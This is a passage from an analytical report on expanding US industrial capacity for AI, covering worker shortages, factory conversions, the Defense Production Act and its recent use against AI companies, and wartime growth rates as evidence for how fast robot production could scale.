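| Server assembly | Weeks to months once chips arrive | Growing, but much of it in Mexico and Taiwan | Complete assembly lines |

More manufacturers of switchgear cabinets would shorten the wait for switchgear only if circuit-breaker manufacturers also expanded. Similarly, even a hundred new suppliers of steel tanks would not raise transformer output without more core steel and more people who can wind coils.

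### Trained workers

The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Data centres need unusually large numbers of them, often in places where few live, and the same people wire factories and power stations. A government could raise wages and move workers between sites within weeks, but this would take them from other construction. Eastland (2026), in *AI让美国再工业化成泡影*, a Chinese opinion column, argues that high pay at data centres is already drawing electrical engineers and technicians away from manufacturing. A crash program would probably draw away more of them, even from the plants that make the program's own transformers.

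Automated factories also need people to repair them. Jesh Ramesh argues in a 2026 *American Affairs* article that automation reduces the need for machine operators but increases the need for skilled maintenance technicians. Ramesh once managed maintenance for ten plants at a paper company, where an hour's unplanned stoppage could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Experienced technicians diagnose faults from a machine's sound and vibration and remember modifications that nobody wrote down, so plants lose that knowledge when they retire.

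His argument is a useful warning against assuming that robots would remove the labour limit, although he founded a maintenance-technology company and so has an interest in making it. The widely quoted forecast that 1.9 million American manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2033 deserves more caution. It comes from Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, an affiliate of NAM, and employers can respond to a shortage by raising pay or training people. Manufacturers had 522,000 vacancies in August 2026, well below their average of 756,000 between 2021 and 2023. China has shortages too, with officials there estimating that it lacked more than ten million highly skilled workers in digital industries and smart manufacturing in 2025.

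During the war, managers made up for a shortage of craftsmen by dividing skilled work into simpler jobs, as Boeing did with the B-17. Builders can similarly make a data centre's electrical and cooling rooms in a factory and deliver them almost finished. New workers can then repeat one task under supervision, while licensed electricians connect the rooms on site. Singhal and colleagues estimate that building off site could halve the time industrial projects take and cut capital costs by 10 to 20 percent. If that is even partly right, idle car plants may be best used to build parts of data centres.

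### What recent conversions achieved

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that fully retooling an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, while building a new one takes two years or more. Their main example is Ford's three-million-square-foot factory in Louisville, Kentucky, which they say switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

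That figure covers only the retooling. Ford announced the Louisville project in August 2025, went on making its old models there until December, and planned to deliver the first electric pickups in 2027. Even on Ford's schedule, getting from decision to first output would take at least 16 months, and Ford had begun designing the pickup years earlier. The project reuses the building, much of the workforce and Ford's knowledge of car assembly, so it resembles Detroit's wartime production of trucks more than its production of tanks.

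Battery plants are a more direct test for AI, because data centres can use storage batteries for backup and to draw less grid power at busy times. Weak demand for electric cars left several plants with spare capacity. LG Energy Solution, a Korean battery maker, paused work on a new storage-battery plant in Arizona in 2024 and moved the planned production to its existing site at Holland, Michigan. Production there began by June 2025, about a year before the Arizona plant was due to open. LG reused a building and lines meant for car batteries, and it already knew how to make the storage cells.

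Ford's conversion was more extensive. In December 2025 it announced that it would convert its battery plant at Glendale, Kentucky, from car batteries to storage systems for the grid and data centres. It expected first output within 18 months and planned to spend about $2 billion over two years, almost four times the cost of Hitachi's new transformer plant. Ford kept the building but needed new equipment for a different type of cell. It also dismissed about 1,600 workers and planned to hire 2,100 later, so it did not keep its trained workforce, which is supposed to be one advantage of conversion.

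The former General Motors plant at Lordstown, Ohio, has had a longer and less successful conversion. GM stopped making cars there in 2019. A start-up, Lordstown Motors, then bought it to make electric pickups but completed only a few dozen, which shows that an empty car plant is of little use without a product that is ready to make. Foxconn took over in 2022, and in August 2025 sold the land, building and machinery for $375 million to SoftBank, the Japanese investment company. SoftBank planned to make AI servers and other data-centre equipment there, with Foxconn as the operator, but the sale set no date for the first servers. The plant has a very large building, a strong power supply and workers nearby, but its equipment for welding and painting cars is of little use for making servers.

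### Are the supplier networks gone?

Detroit's wartime output depended on a dense network of subcontractors. Eastland argues that when manufacturing moved abroad, so did the close links between factories, engineers and researchers that help companies raise output and cut defects. Denain and Rivière write that China's robot makers now benefit from such links. Their suppliers, assemblers and customers are often in the same district, so they can test and change a new part far faster than companies spread across several countries. New factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months to build, and Tesla's in Shanghai produced trial cars eight months after groundbreaking.

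Wanek accepts much of this but still argues for conversion. He thinks modern weapons and global supply chains make it harder than it was in the 1940s, and that converted lines alone may be unable to make many advanced systems. But expanding established contractors would also be expensive, and the extra capacity might sit idle for years in peacetime. Converting civilian firms could avoid some of that cost, bring in new technology and spread production across more sites, which would make it harder for an enemy to disrupt. It could also give workers experience of both civilian and defense production before a crisis.

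Wanek's evidence on available capacity is weaker. He counts 632,885 small businesses in manufacturing, but NAM counts only 239,265 manufacturing firms of all sizes, about three-quarters of which have fewer than 20 employees. His count probably includes people who work for themselves. A one-person machine shop may be a good subcontractor, but it adds very little capacity. Wanek also doesn't estimate what a conversion would save, and he calls for more research on how much funding a lasting program would need.

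Converting a factory saves the most time or money when the building is the slow or expensive part of a project. For the most complicated wartime products, special machinery took as long as the building, and today's transformer makers also have to wait for core steel and trained workers. LG saved a year because it had suitable production lines as well as a building. But Ford is licensing the technology for its storage batteries from CATL, a Chinese company, which is good evidence that some of the lost knowledge is hard to replace quickly.

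The loss of manufacturing is uneven, though. The United States still has many firms that can stamp, weld and machine metal, and it makes cars, aircraft and air conditioners on a large scale. For cabinets, cooling equipment and prefabricated electrical rooms, Wanek's claim is plausible even without a modern list of suppliers as dense as Detroit's in 1943. Small peacetime orders, like the Army's educational orders before the war, could show which of those firms can meet the electrical industry's standards before anyone needs large quantities from them.

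## Could a president direct industry today as the War Production Board did?

A president could put federal orders ahead of commercial ones at almost any American company today, and could probably make a factory stop producing one thing and produce another. Most of that authority comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which also lets a president finance industrial capacity. But the act does not bind companies abroad, and it provides far less money than the federal government spent on factories in the 1940s. Most of the act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

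### What survives of the wartime powers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in the first months of the Korean War, and its seven titles restored many of the controls of the Second World War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four titles lapse in 1953: the powers to requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans. Three titles remain: Title I, on priorities and allocation; Title III, on paying for industrial capacity; and Title VII, which contains definitions and several smaller powers.

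| Wartime power | Nearest power today | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Priority ratings | Rated orders under Title I | Bind only companies in the United States |
| Allotments of steel, copper and aluminium | Allocation orders under Title I | Need a formal finding of scarcity to control a civilian market |
| Curtailment orders | Title I directives to stop or divert production | Same finding; officials have almost no practice |
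| Government-financed plants | Title III loans, purchases and equipment | Congress must provide the money |
| Seizure of plants | Two older laws on military orders | Narrow and long unused |
| Price and wage controls | None | Need new authority from Congress |

Priority orders are routine, and the Pentagon rates most of its contracts. The Commerce Department's rules provide only two ratings, DO and DX. If a company cannot deliver everything on time, it must fill DO orders before commercial ones, and DX orders before DO ones. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a program for DX, which has kept the top rating from losing its value through overuse, as A-1 did. As in the war, a company must pass the rating on to its suppliers. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both, which was also the penalty for cheating under the Controlled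 Materials Plan. Prices have risen nearly twentyfold since then, so a large company would worry more about a court injunction than about the fine.

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials can tell a company to reserve capacity, to stop making an item, or to switch a plant from one use to another, so a modern curtailment order would not need a new law. But the president would first have to find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs without such controls would seriously disrupt civilian supplies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the act requires them only for controls over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An ordinary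 rated order doesn't need them, though a nationwide limit on phone chips almost certainly would.

Officials have rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War, though in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves in the country. The War Production Board had more than 20,000 employees at its peak, while the Commerce Department bureau that runs the priority system has several hundred, most of whom work on export controls. Rationing high-bandwidth memory among data centres would therefore be legal, but it would be a long time before anyone could administer it.

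Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets competing companies coordinate production without breaking antitrust law, much as the carmakers did through the Automotive Council for War Production. President Trump seems to have begun using this power for munitions. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes his memorandum of 11 June 2026, in which he found a possible "direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", as the act requires before such agreements. Chip and packaging companies could use the same exemption to share capacity.

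### Paying for plants and seizing them

Under Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the government can lend to manufacturers, guarantee their loans, commit to buying their output, and install its own equipment in private plants. The Defense Plant Corporation used similar methods, but with much larger sums. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in DPA appropriations since fiscal 2020, of which $10 billion was for the pandemic. TSMC alone plans to spend more than four times the $13.1 billion on new capacity in 2026. In March 2023 President Biden made advanced packaging and circuit boards eligible for Title III support, and the Pentagon set aside $50 million for them, less than the price of one EUV machine.

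The DPA fund can carry over no more than $750 million from one year to the next, enough for one large transformer factory and part of a second. Purchases and subsidies that exceed $50 million for a single industrial shortage also need an act of Congress, although a president can waive that requirement in a national emergency. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA money for fiscal 2027, including $6.8 billion for chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. That would be a large increase, but Congress has not provided the money. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap law now funding the government bars the Pentagon from starting new production or raising existing production rates.

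A president has much less power to seize a plant. In 1952 Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. A surviving provision of the Military Selective Service Act lets a president take over a plant that refuses a priority order for goods Congress has authorized for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission. The Energy Department inherited much of the commission's work, so a government lawyer might try to stretch this provision to cover a supercomputer at a weapons laboratory. Another law allows seizure only in war or when war is imminent.

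Declaring a national emergency only activates powers that Congress has already written into other laws. A president would need a new act of Congress to gain a general power to seize data centres or to fix the price of accelerators.

### When the act expires

The DPA has had an expiry date since 1950, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. The defense bill of December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap law that Trump signed in early September then moved the date to 11 December (text from the Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

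The House has voted for a longer renewal, to 2031, in its annual defense bill. The bill passed by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defense bill with another stopgap. Negotiators were still arguing about money for the war with Iran.

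The act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025, though some sections never expire, including one that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying an order. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that during a lapse agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, but can arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts that are already rated. A short lapse would therefore do little harm to missile production, but it could stop a new AI program from getting priority.

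Renewal may also change the act. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also raise the fund's cap to $2 billion and allow larger Title III purchases without an act of Congress. Together, these changes would make it easier for a president to pay companies and harder to compel them. The emergency condition would be easy to meet, however, since a president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation.

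Proposed text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would set a stricter limit, letting a president control the civilian distribution of a material for one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days. Eighteen months is long enough to divert wafers from phone chips to AI accelerators, but the wartime ban on making cars lasted about twice as long.

### An order to a chip company

Suppose the Energy Department wants 200,000 accelerators a month for a federal AI project, and Nvidia expects to receive 800,000 a month from its suppliers. The government would first have to decide that the project promotes the national defense, which the Defense Production Act defines broadly enough to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. The department could then place a rated order. Nvidia would have to accept it on its usual terms and could not charge more than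 it charges comparable commercial customers. Nvidia's other customers, including Microsoft and Amazon, would share the remaining 600,000.

The order would work even though TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, because Nvidia, an American company, decides who receives them. But it would not add to the 800,000 accelerators.

If the department wanted a million a month, Nvidia would have to ask its suppliers for more. It could pass the rating to Micron's American plants and to TSMC's Arizona fab, which would have to put the work ahead of Apple's phone chips. The rating would have no legal force at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, at SK Hynix in South Korea or at ASML in the Netherlands. American laws normally apply only within American territory unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and American officials can't enforce an order in Taiwan. Since most packaging is still in Asia, even the wafers from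 Arizona would probably have to leave American jurisdiction to be made into accelerators.

Washington has other ways to put pressure on foreign suppliers. Because ASML's EUV machines contain American light sources, export controls give the United States a say in who can buy them. The United States can use these controls to block sales to China, but not to make ASML serve an American customer first. Under security-of-supply arrangements with the Pentagon, some allies also agree to encourage their companies to give American defense orders priority. In August 2024, the Pentagon's list of these allies included the Netherlands and South Korea but not Taiwan. Compliance is voluntary, and a Dutch minister who also wanted chips for European companies could refuse.

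Nvidia would lose little money, because the government would pay its normal price. Its other customers would bear most of the losses and would struggle to recover them. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because military work came first. Eastern sued and won about $24.5 million from a jury, but in 1976 an appeals court overturned the verdict, ruling that the DPA protected the manufacturer even when officials had asked for priority informally.

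Suing the government would probably fail too. In the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year, which left a company called Omnia without the cheap steel plate it had contracted to buy. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not Omnia's contract. A cloud company that lost a year's accelerators this way would probably have to absorb the loss.

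Nvidia could argue that the project has little to do with defense, but courts usually defer to a president on that question. A company has a better case against an order for something it doesn't sell, because the Commerce Department's rules let it reject a rated order for a product or service it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. Amazon rents out computing time, so the government could probably make it run a federal training job ahead of other customers' work. A developer that uses its data center only for its own models doesn't sell computing time, so the government would need an allocation order for the facility itself. The owner could then argue that the order amounted to taking private property, for which the Constitution requires just compensation.

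The government also could not make anyone stay in their job, because Title I excludes contracts of employment. Engineers who objected to a project could resign.

### Using the act on AI companies

The act's first major use on AI was to collect information. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used Title VII to require developers to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to report the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the reports could become a regular record of the country's compute.

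In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted the military to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that the Pentagon had threatened to use the DPA to force the company to remove the restrictions, and to label it a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory, since the label implied that the company was a danger, while using the DPA implied that its product was essential. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic then sued over the label, so its lawsuit did not test the DPA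 threat.

That threat combined two demands of very different legal strength. An order to keep selling the existing Claude would have resembled any other rated order. An order to sell it without restrictions would have changed Anthropic's regular terms of sale, and an order to retrain the model would have required a product that Anthropic did not supply. The government could have argued that Title I is broader than the Commerce Department's rules, and Anthropic could have argued that forcing it to retrain the model violated its freedom of speech. No court has settled these questions.

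The second reported threat concerned Nvidia's choice of chief executive. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting he had been unfaithful to his wife, amid allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese agent. The board reinstated him eleven days later. On 25 November the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the DPA as leverage over the board. The Pentagon denied the report, and a defense official told Newsweek that the conversations "never happened" (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and nobody has reported an order.

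The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the act does not let a president change a private company's staff. But an administration official told the Post that the act could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would cut its profits. A board might give way to avoid that even if it expected to win in court. Trump said he had "convinced" the board to bring Huang back.

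### Signing up manufacturers in advance

A government could instead recruit companies before a crisis, as in the proposed Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network that Wanek's study set out to design. Its name recalls the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies in return for government business. A car-parts company in the network might agree to make missile casings in a crisis, and the government would pay beforehand for some of the tools, training and trial production. The company would then already have accepted the product and the terms, which a DPA order cannot guarantee.

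Wanek judges the proposed $131 million far too little, and the cost of real conversions supports him. Ford expects to spend about $2 billion converting its Kentucky battery plant, so the network's budget would cover less than 7 percent of that project. Divided among 100 companies, the budget would give each $1.31 million, which could pay for production studies and small trial orders like those of 1938 to 1940, but not for production lines kept ready. For an AI buildup, the money would go furthest on switchgear cabinets and cooling equipment.

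### Has the act outgrown its purpose?

Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks Congress has let the DPA drift far from mobilization. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), he argues that presidents of both parties use it to subsidize favoured industries, under a definition of national defense that keeps expanding. Recent spending gives him plenty of evidence. Biden used Title III for clean energy. Under Trump, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), and Roll Call reported money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (*Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). Dan Farber, an environmental law scholar with quite different politics, also reads the act as allowing heavy-handed control of the economy,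 and jokes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) that a truly socialist president would do well to study it.

Supporters of stronger peacetime authority want the government to build capacity before it needs it. Even Schadlow's Hudson Institute report, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, acknowledges that some of the law's hundreds of uses had little to do with defense. But the record of 1940 and 1941 supports the case for building early, because most of the plants that armed the country in 1943 were under way before Pearl Harbor. A law that took effect only after an emergency began would come too late, as the Army's 1939 plan would have.

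Grabow's complaint is mainly about subsidies. It is a good reason for Congress to decide which industries get Title III money, but a weaker reason to give up priority orders, which cost taxpayers little and which the Pentagon uses every day. The two AI disputes raise a different problem with Title I. In the first, the Pentagon wanted to change a supplier's terms, and in the second, if the Post's sources are right, officials wanted to influence the choice of a chief executive. Neither threat would have increased supply. Requiring a declared emergency would not prevent such threats, but Congress could require every Title I order to name the goods the government needs and the shortage that justifies the order.

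## Do wartime growth rates show how fast robots and factories could multiply?

The estimates so far assume that people run the factories and do most of the work in them. Some forecasters expect AI and robots to take over both jobs, and several of them cite the American conversion as evidence of how fast this could begin. The wartime figures show that output of a single product can grow several-fold a year for two or three years. They are much weaker evidence about how fast a whole economy of robots could grow, because that growth would depend on robots and factories producing more robots and factories, and bomber plants did not produce more bomber plants.

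Suppose AI systems could design machines, plan production and control robots as well as the best human engineers and workers. A robot that could replace a factory worker would soon earn back its price, so companies would want as many as they could get. Each batch of robots could help build the next factory. The workforce would grow as fast as factories could make robots, whereas a human worker takes almost twenty years to grow up. But manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, so the first large batches would have to come from existing factories staffed by people. Forecasters use American industry's wartime conversion as evidence of how fast this first step could happen.

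### Shulman, *AI 2027* and the car factories

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the economics of advanced AI, made the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He pointed out that robot makers produce hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, while carmakers produce more than 60 million cars. He estimated that carmakers could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same total weight in robots as they do in cars. He cited the wartime conversion as a precedent and added that Americans had managed it without superhuman intelligence to direct them.

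The estimate is about right by weight, since 60 million cars of 1.5 tonnes each weigh as much as a billion robots of 90 kilograms each. But weight was a poor predictor of what wartime carmakers could produce. An aircraft engine weighs less than a truck, yet a car-engine factory needed about 23 months to reach full production of aircraft engines. Robot joints, like aircraft engines, need precise parts that car plants don't make. Shulman credited the wartime surge to converted civilian industry, but the most complex weapons came mainly from new plants.

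In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, superintelligent AI directs the construction of factories in special economic zones in 2028. By the end of that year the zones make a million robots a month. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how car factories switched to making planes and tanks in the war, and suppose that AI could manage a similar conversion about five times faster. For robot production, they mention converting existing factories but do not specify car plants.

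The authors call the fivefold speed-up a reasonable guess but say they are very uncertain about it. American industry reached a rate of 50,000 aircraft a year 27 months after May 1940, and its peak output of munitions after 42 months. At five times the speed, those milestones would take roughly five and a half and eight and a half months, which is close to the story's timetable.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also calculate that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, and they estimate that the plant weighs well under a million tons. The calculation leaves out the steel mills, mines, parts makers and power stations that supply the plant, which a robot economy would also have to reproduce.

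Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, thinks converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years, though he accepts that it could take much longer. Production would have to grow about ninefold every year from the 2025 output of humanoids. A commenter on the piece recalled that American combat aircraft production grew about tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. Official totals for all military aircraft show somewhat slower growth, about eightfold from 1940 to 1942, then 1.8-fold in 1943 and 1.1-fold in 1944.

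### The three stages of an industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a possible buildup that begins with people doing the physical work while AI watches through cameras and microphones and tells them what to do. They estimate that this first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, because individual workers would become twice as productive, better planning would triple what firms produce, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the total again.

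Wartime experience is a reason to doubt a gain that large. Under intense pressure, aircraft makers got only about 40 percent more aircraft from each unit of labour and floor space. AI might find improvements that wartime managers missed. But the three factors probably overlap, because well-run firms tend to have productive workers, and doubling the number of manual workers cannot double output without more machines and materials.

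In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. No single robot would copy itself. Instead, a network of factories would make the parts for all the machines in the network. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways:

- American manufacturers add about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce new capital worth as much as what they have. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.
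- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories, and building them quickly, would raise the cost and stretch the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour might bring it back to about a year.

The main text of Davidson and Hadshar's paper gives a first doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". Either would be much faster than the six years the world's robots most recently took to double. Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate, because robots should become cheaper to make as more of them are built. As precedents they cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have doubled about every two years, but they do not cite the war.

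The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build other machines and the doubling time falls to weeks or days. Davidson and Hadshar base those figures on how fast rats and fruit flies multiply. These animals show that copying this fast is physically possible, but not that engineers could build machines that do it and also make everything else an economy needs.

### Epoch AI's production multipliers

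Denain and Rivière, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in April 2026, try to measure how a surge in demand affects production. For six products, they compare the annual production multiplier (one year's output divided by the previous year's) before and after a war created an urgent need. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
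|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 5.6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 5.4 months |
| Small drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

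This formula turns a multiplier into a doubling time:

Doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual multiplier)

For American tanks, ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 4.47 is 1.497, so output doubled about every 5.6 months.

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock raises the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Four of the six cases fall in that range, while synthetic rubber is far above it and small drones are below it. It is reasonable to leave out rubber because its output started from almost nothing.

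Denain and Rivière then apply the range to robots. Production of four-legged robots, used mainly for inspection and security, has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2-fold growth a year, or a doubling every seven months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1-fold growth, or a doubling every five months. For slower-growing types, such as drones and robotic arms, they estimate doublings every 10 to 16 months.

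In their main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume that humanoid production will have reached 200,000 a year by then, and that its growth will have slowed to a doubling every nine months. Three years of growth at the accelerated rates would bring production to between 10 million and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière check that result by estimating the factory space and workers it would require. Agility Robotics plans to make 10,000 humanoids a year in a 70,000-square-foot factory. They assume it reaches 60 percent of that target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running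 them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

The assumed production rate is the weak point, because Agility's factory currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, at most a twelfth of that rate. Floor space is less of a problem. American aircraft, engine and propeller makers added about 160 million square feet between January 1940 and December 1943, so a determined country could build 110 million in three or four years.

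The supply of parts is a tighter limit. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six of them, so robot makers could build only 500,000 humanoids a year even if they took the entire supply. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. Torque sensors and position encoders would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful enough for far higher output.

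Denain and Rivière think surging demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers don't need cleanrooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding production. But the estimate assumes simple hands. Each hand of Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators, the motors that move its joints. If the industry followed that design, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers, and the same supply would be enough for at most about 5 million robots a year.

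The table gives their forecasts for the end of 2030 once they allow for these limits. The forecasts are yearly production rates, not the number of robots in use.

| Robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate at the end of 2030, after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million most likely |
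| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The range for humanoids is lower than the range from the multipliers alone, because building new factories and reducer plants would take up much of the first year. The lower range is the better guide because it is based on robot parts and factory space, and would hold even if the wartime comparison were wrong.

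### How reliable are the multipliers?

The factor for American tanks depends heavily on which years it covers. The multiplier of 4.47 matches the average yearly growth in the Army's totals from 1940 to 1943, when output rose from 331 tanks to 29,497. Output grew twelvefold in the first year, sixfold in the second and by less than a fifth in the third. Ending the period in 1942 would raise the average multiplier to 8.7, or 3.4 times the earlier rate. Ending it in 1944, by which time the Army wanted far fewer tanks, would lower the average to 2.7, barely above the earlier rate.

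Tank output could grow twelvefold in 1941 only because it started so low. Humanoid robot production also starts low, so very fast growth in its first years would be unsurprising. That growth would be weak evidence of how fast production could grow once it reached ten million robots a year.

The drone figure, an annual multiplier of 1.32, probably describes the world drone industry as a whole, not production for the war in Ukraine. Denain and Rivière report that output of small drones for that war began in artisans' workshops and passed two million a year. At a multiplier of 1.32, output would take more than eight years to grow even tenfold, so production for the war must have grown much faster.

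Six cases would be a small sample even if all the figures were sound, and Denain and Rivière chose cases in which production rose. They put more distant cases, such as satellites and pandemic goods, in separate notes.

The largest assumption is that a wartime acceleration would multiply robots' existing growth. Fighter production was growing by 25 percent a year before its shock, while humanoid production would be growing by about 150 percent a year (2.5-fold) even after the assumed slowdown. Multiplying the humanoid trend by 2.2 gives about 5.5-fold growth a year for three years, faster than any of the six industries achieved after its shock.

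A more cautious method assumes that humanoid production grows only as fast as one of those industries did after its shock. From 200,000 a year, production would reach 1.4 million a year after three years at the Soviet tank rate, 4.4 million at the American fighter rate, and 18 million at the American tank rate. The first two figures are close to what Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable or plausible.

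The choice of trend can also matter more than the shock. If humanoid robot output kept doubling every six months from its 2025 level, it would reach about 16 million a year in 2030 without any shock. Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity rather than useful work.

### Could AI direction beat wartime rates?

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots, either of which could make their estimates too low. They also note that demand for a machine able to do most manual work could be far larger than any in their table. However, wartime governments could order whole industries to change products, which a company with a valuable robot cannot do.

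Tank production supports the case for faster growth in one respect. Output levelled off in 1943 while plants still had spare capacity, largely because the Army wanted other things more. Companies that could sell every robot they made would not have that reason to stop increasing output.

Todd guesses that a superintelligence could make the buildup two to ten times faster than anything in history. The speedup depends on how much of the time goes to work that AI can shorten. Suppose converting a factory takes 20 months: ten for design, planning and training, and ten for making and installing machines. If AI cut the design, planning and training to one month but left the rest unchanged, the conversion would take 11 months, which is less than twice as fast. To make the conversion five times faster, AI would also have to cut the time for making and installing machines to three months.

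AI could shorten that part too, by finding idle machine tools, running toolmakers' plants at night and redesigning products to suit the machines available. But carmakers needed 23 months for aircraft engines, and a fivefold speed-up would cut that to less than five. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory in China takes six to nine months even when cost is not a constraint. A fivefold speed-up is more plausible for simple robots in suitable factories than for a product that needs new precision machinery.

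In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Rob Wiblin asks whether complicated machinery might copy itself slowly, as large animals do. Shulman replies that wild animals grow slowly largely because food is hard to find, and that well-fed farm chickens reach an enormous size in six weeks. People also need years of education, while a trained AI can be copied immediately. These are good points about food and learning, but they don't explain why chip factories take three to five years to reach full output.

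Sceptics expect a much longer delay. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. The speaker compares this to Waymo, which has working self-driving technology but still needs years to expand. The estimates differ partly because Denain and Rivière start when robots are already useful enough to cause a surge in demand, while the Asterisk estimate also includes the years needed to turn a prototype into a cheap and reliable product.

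### How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

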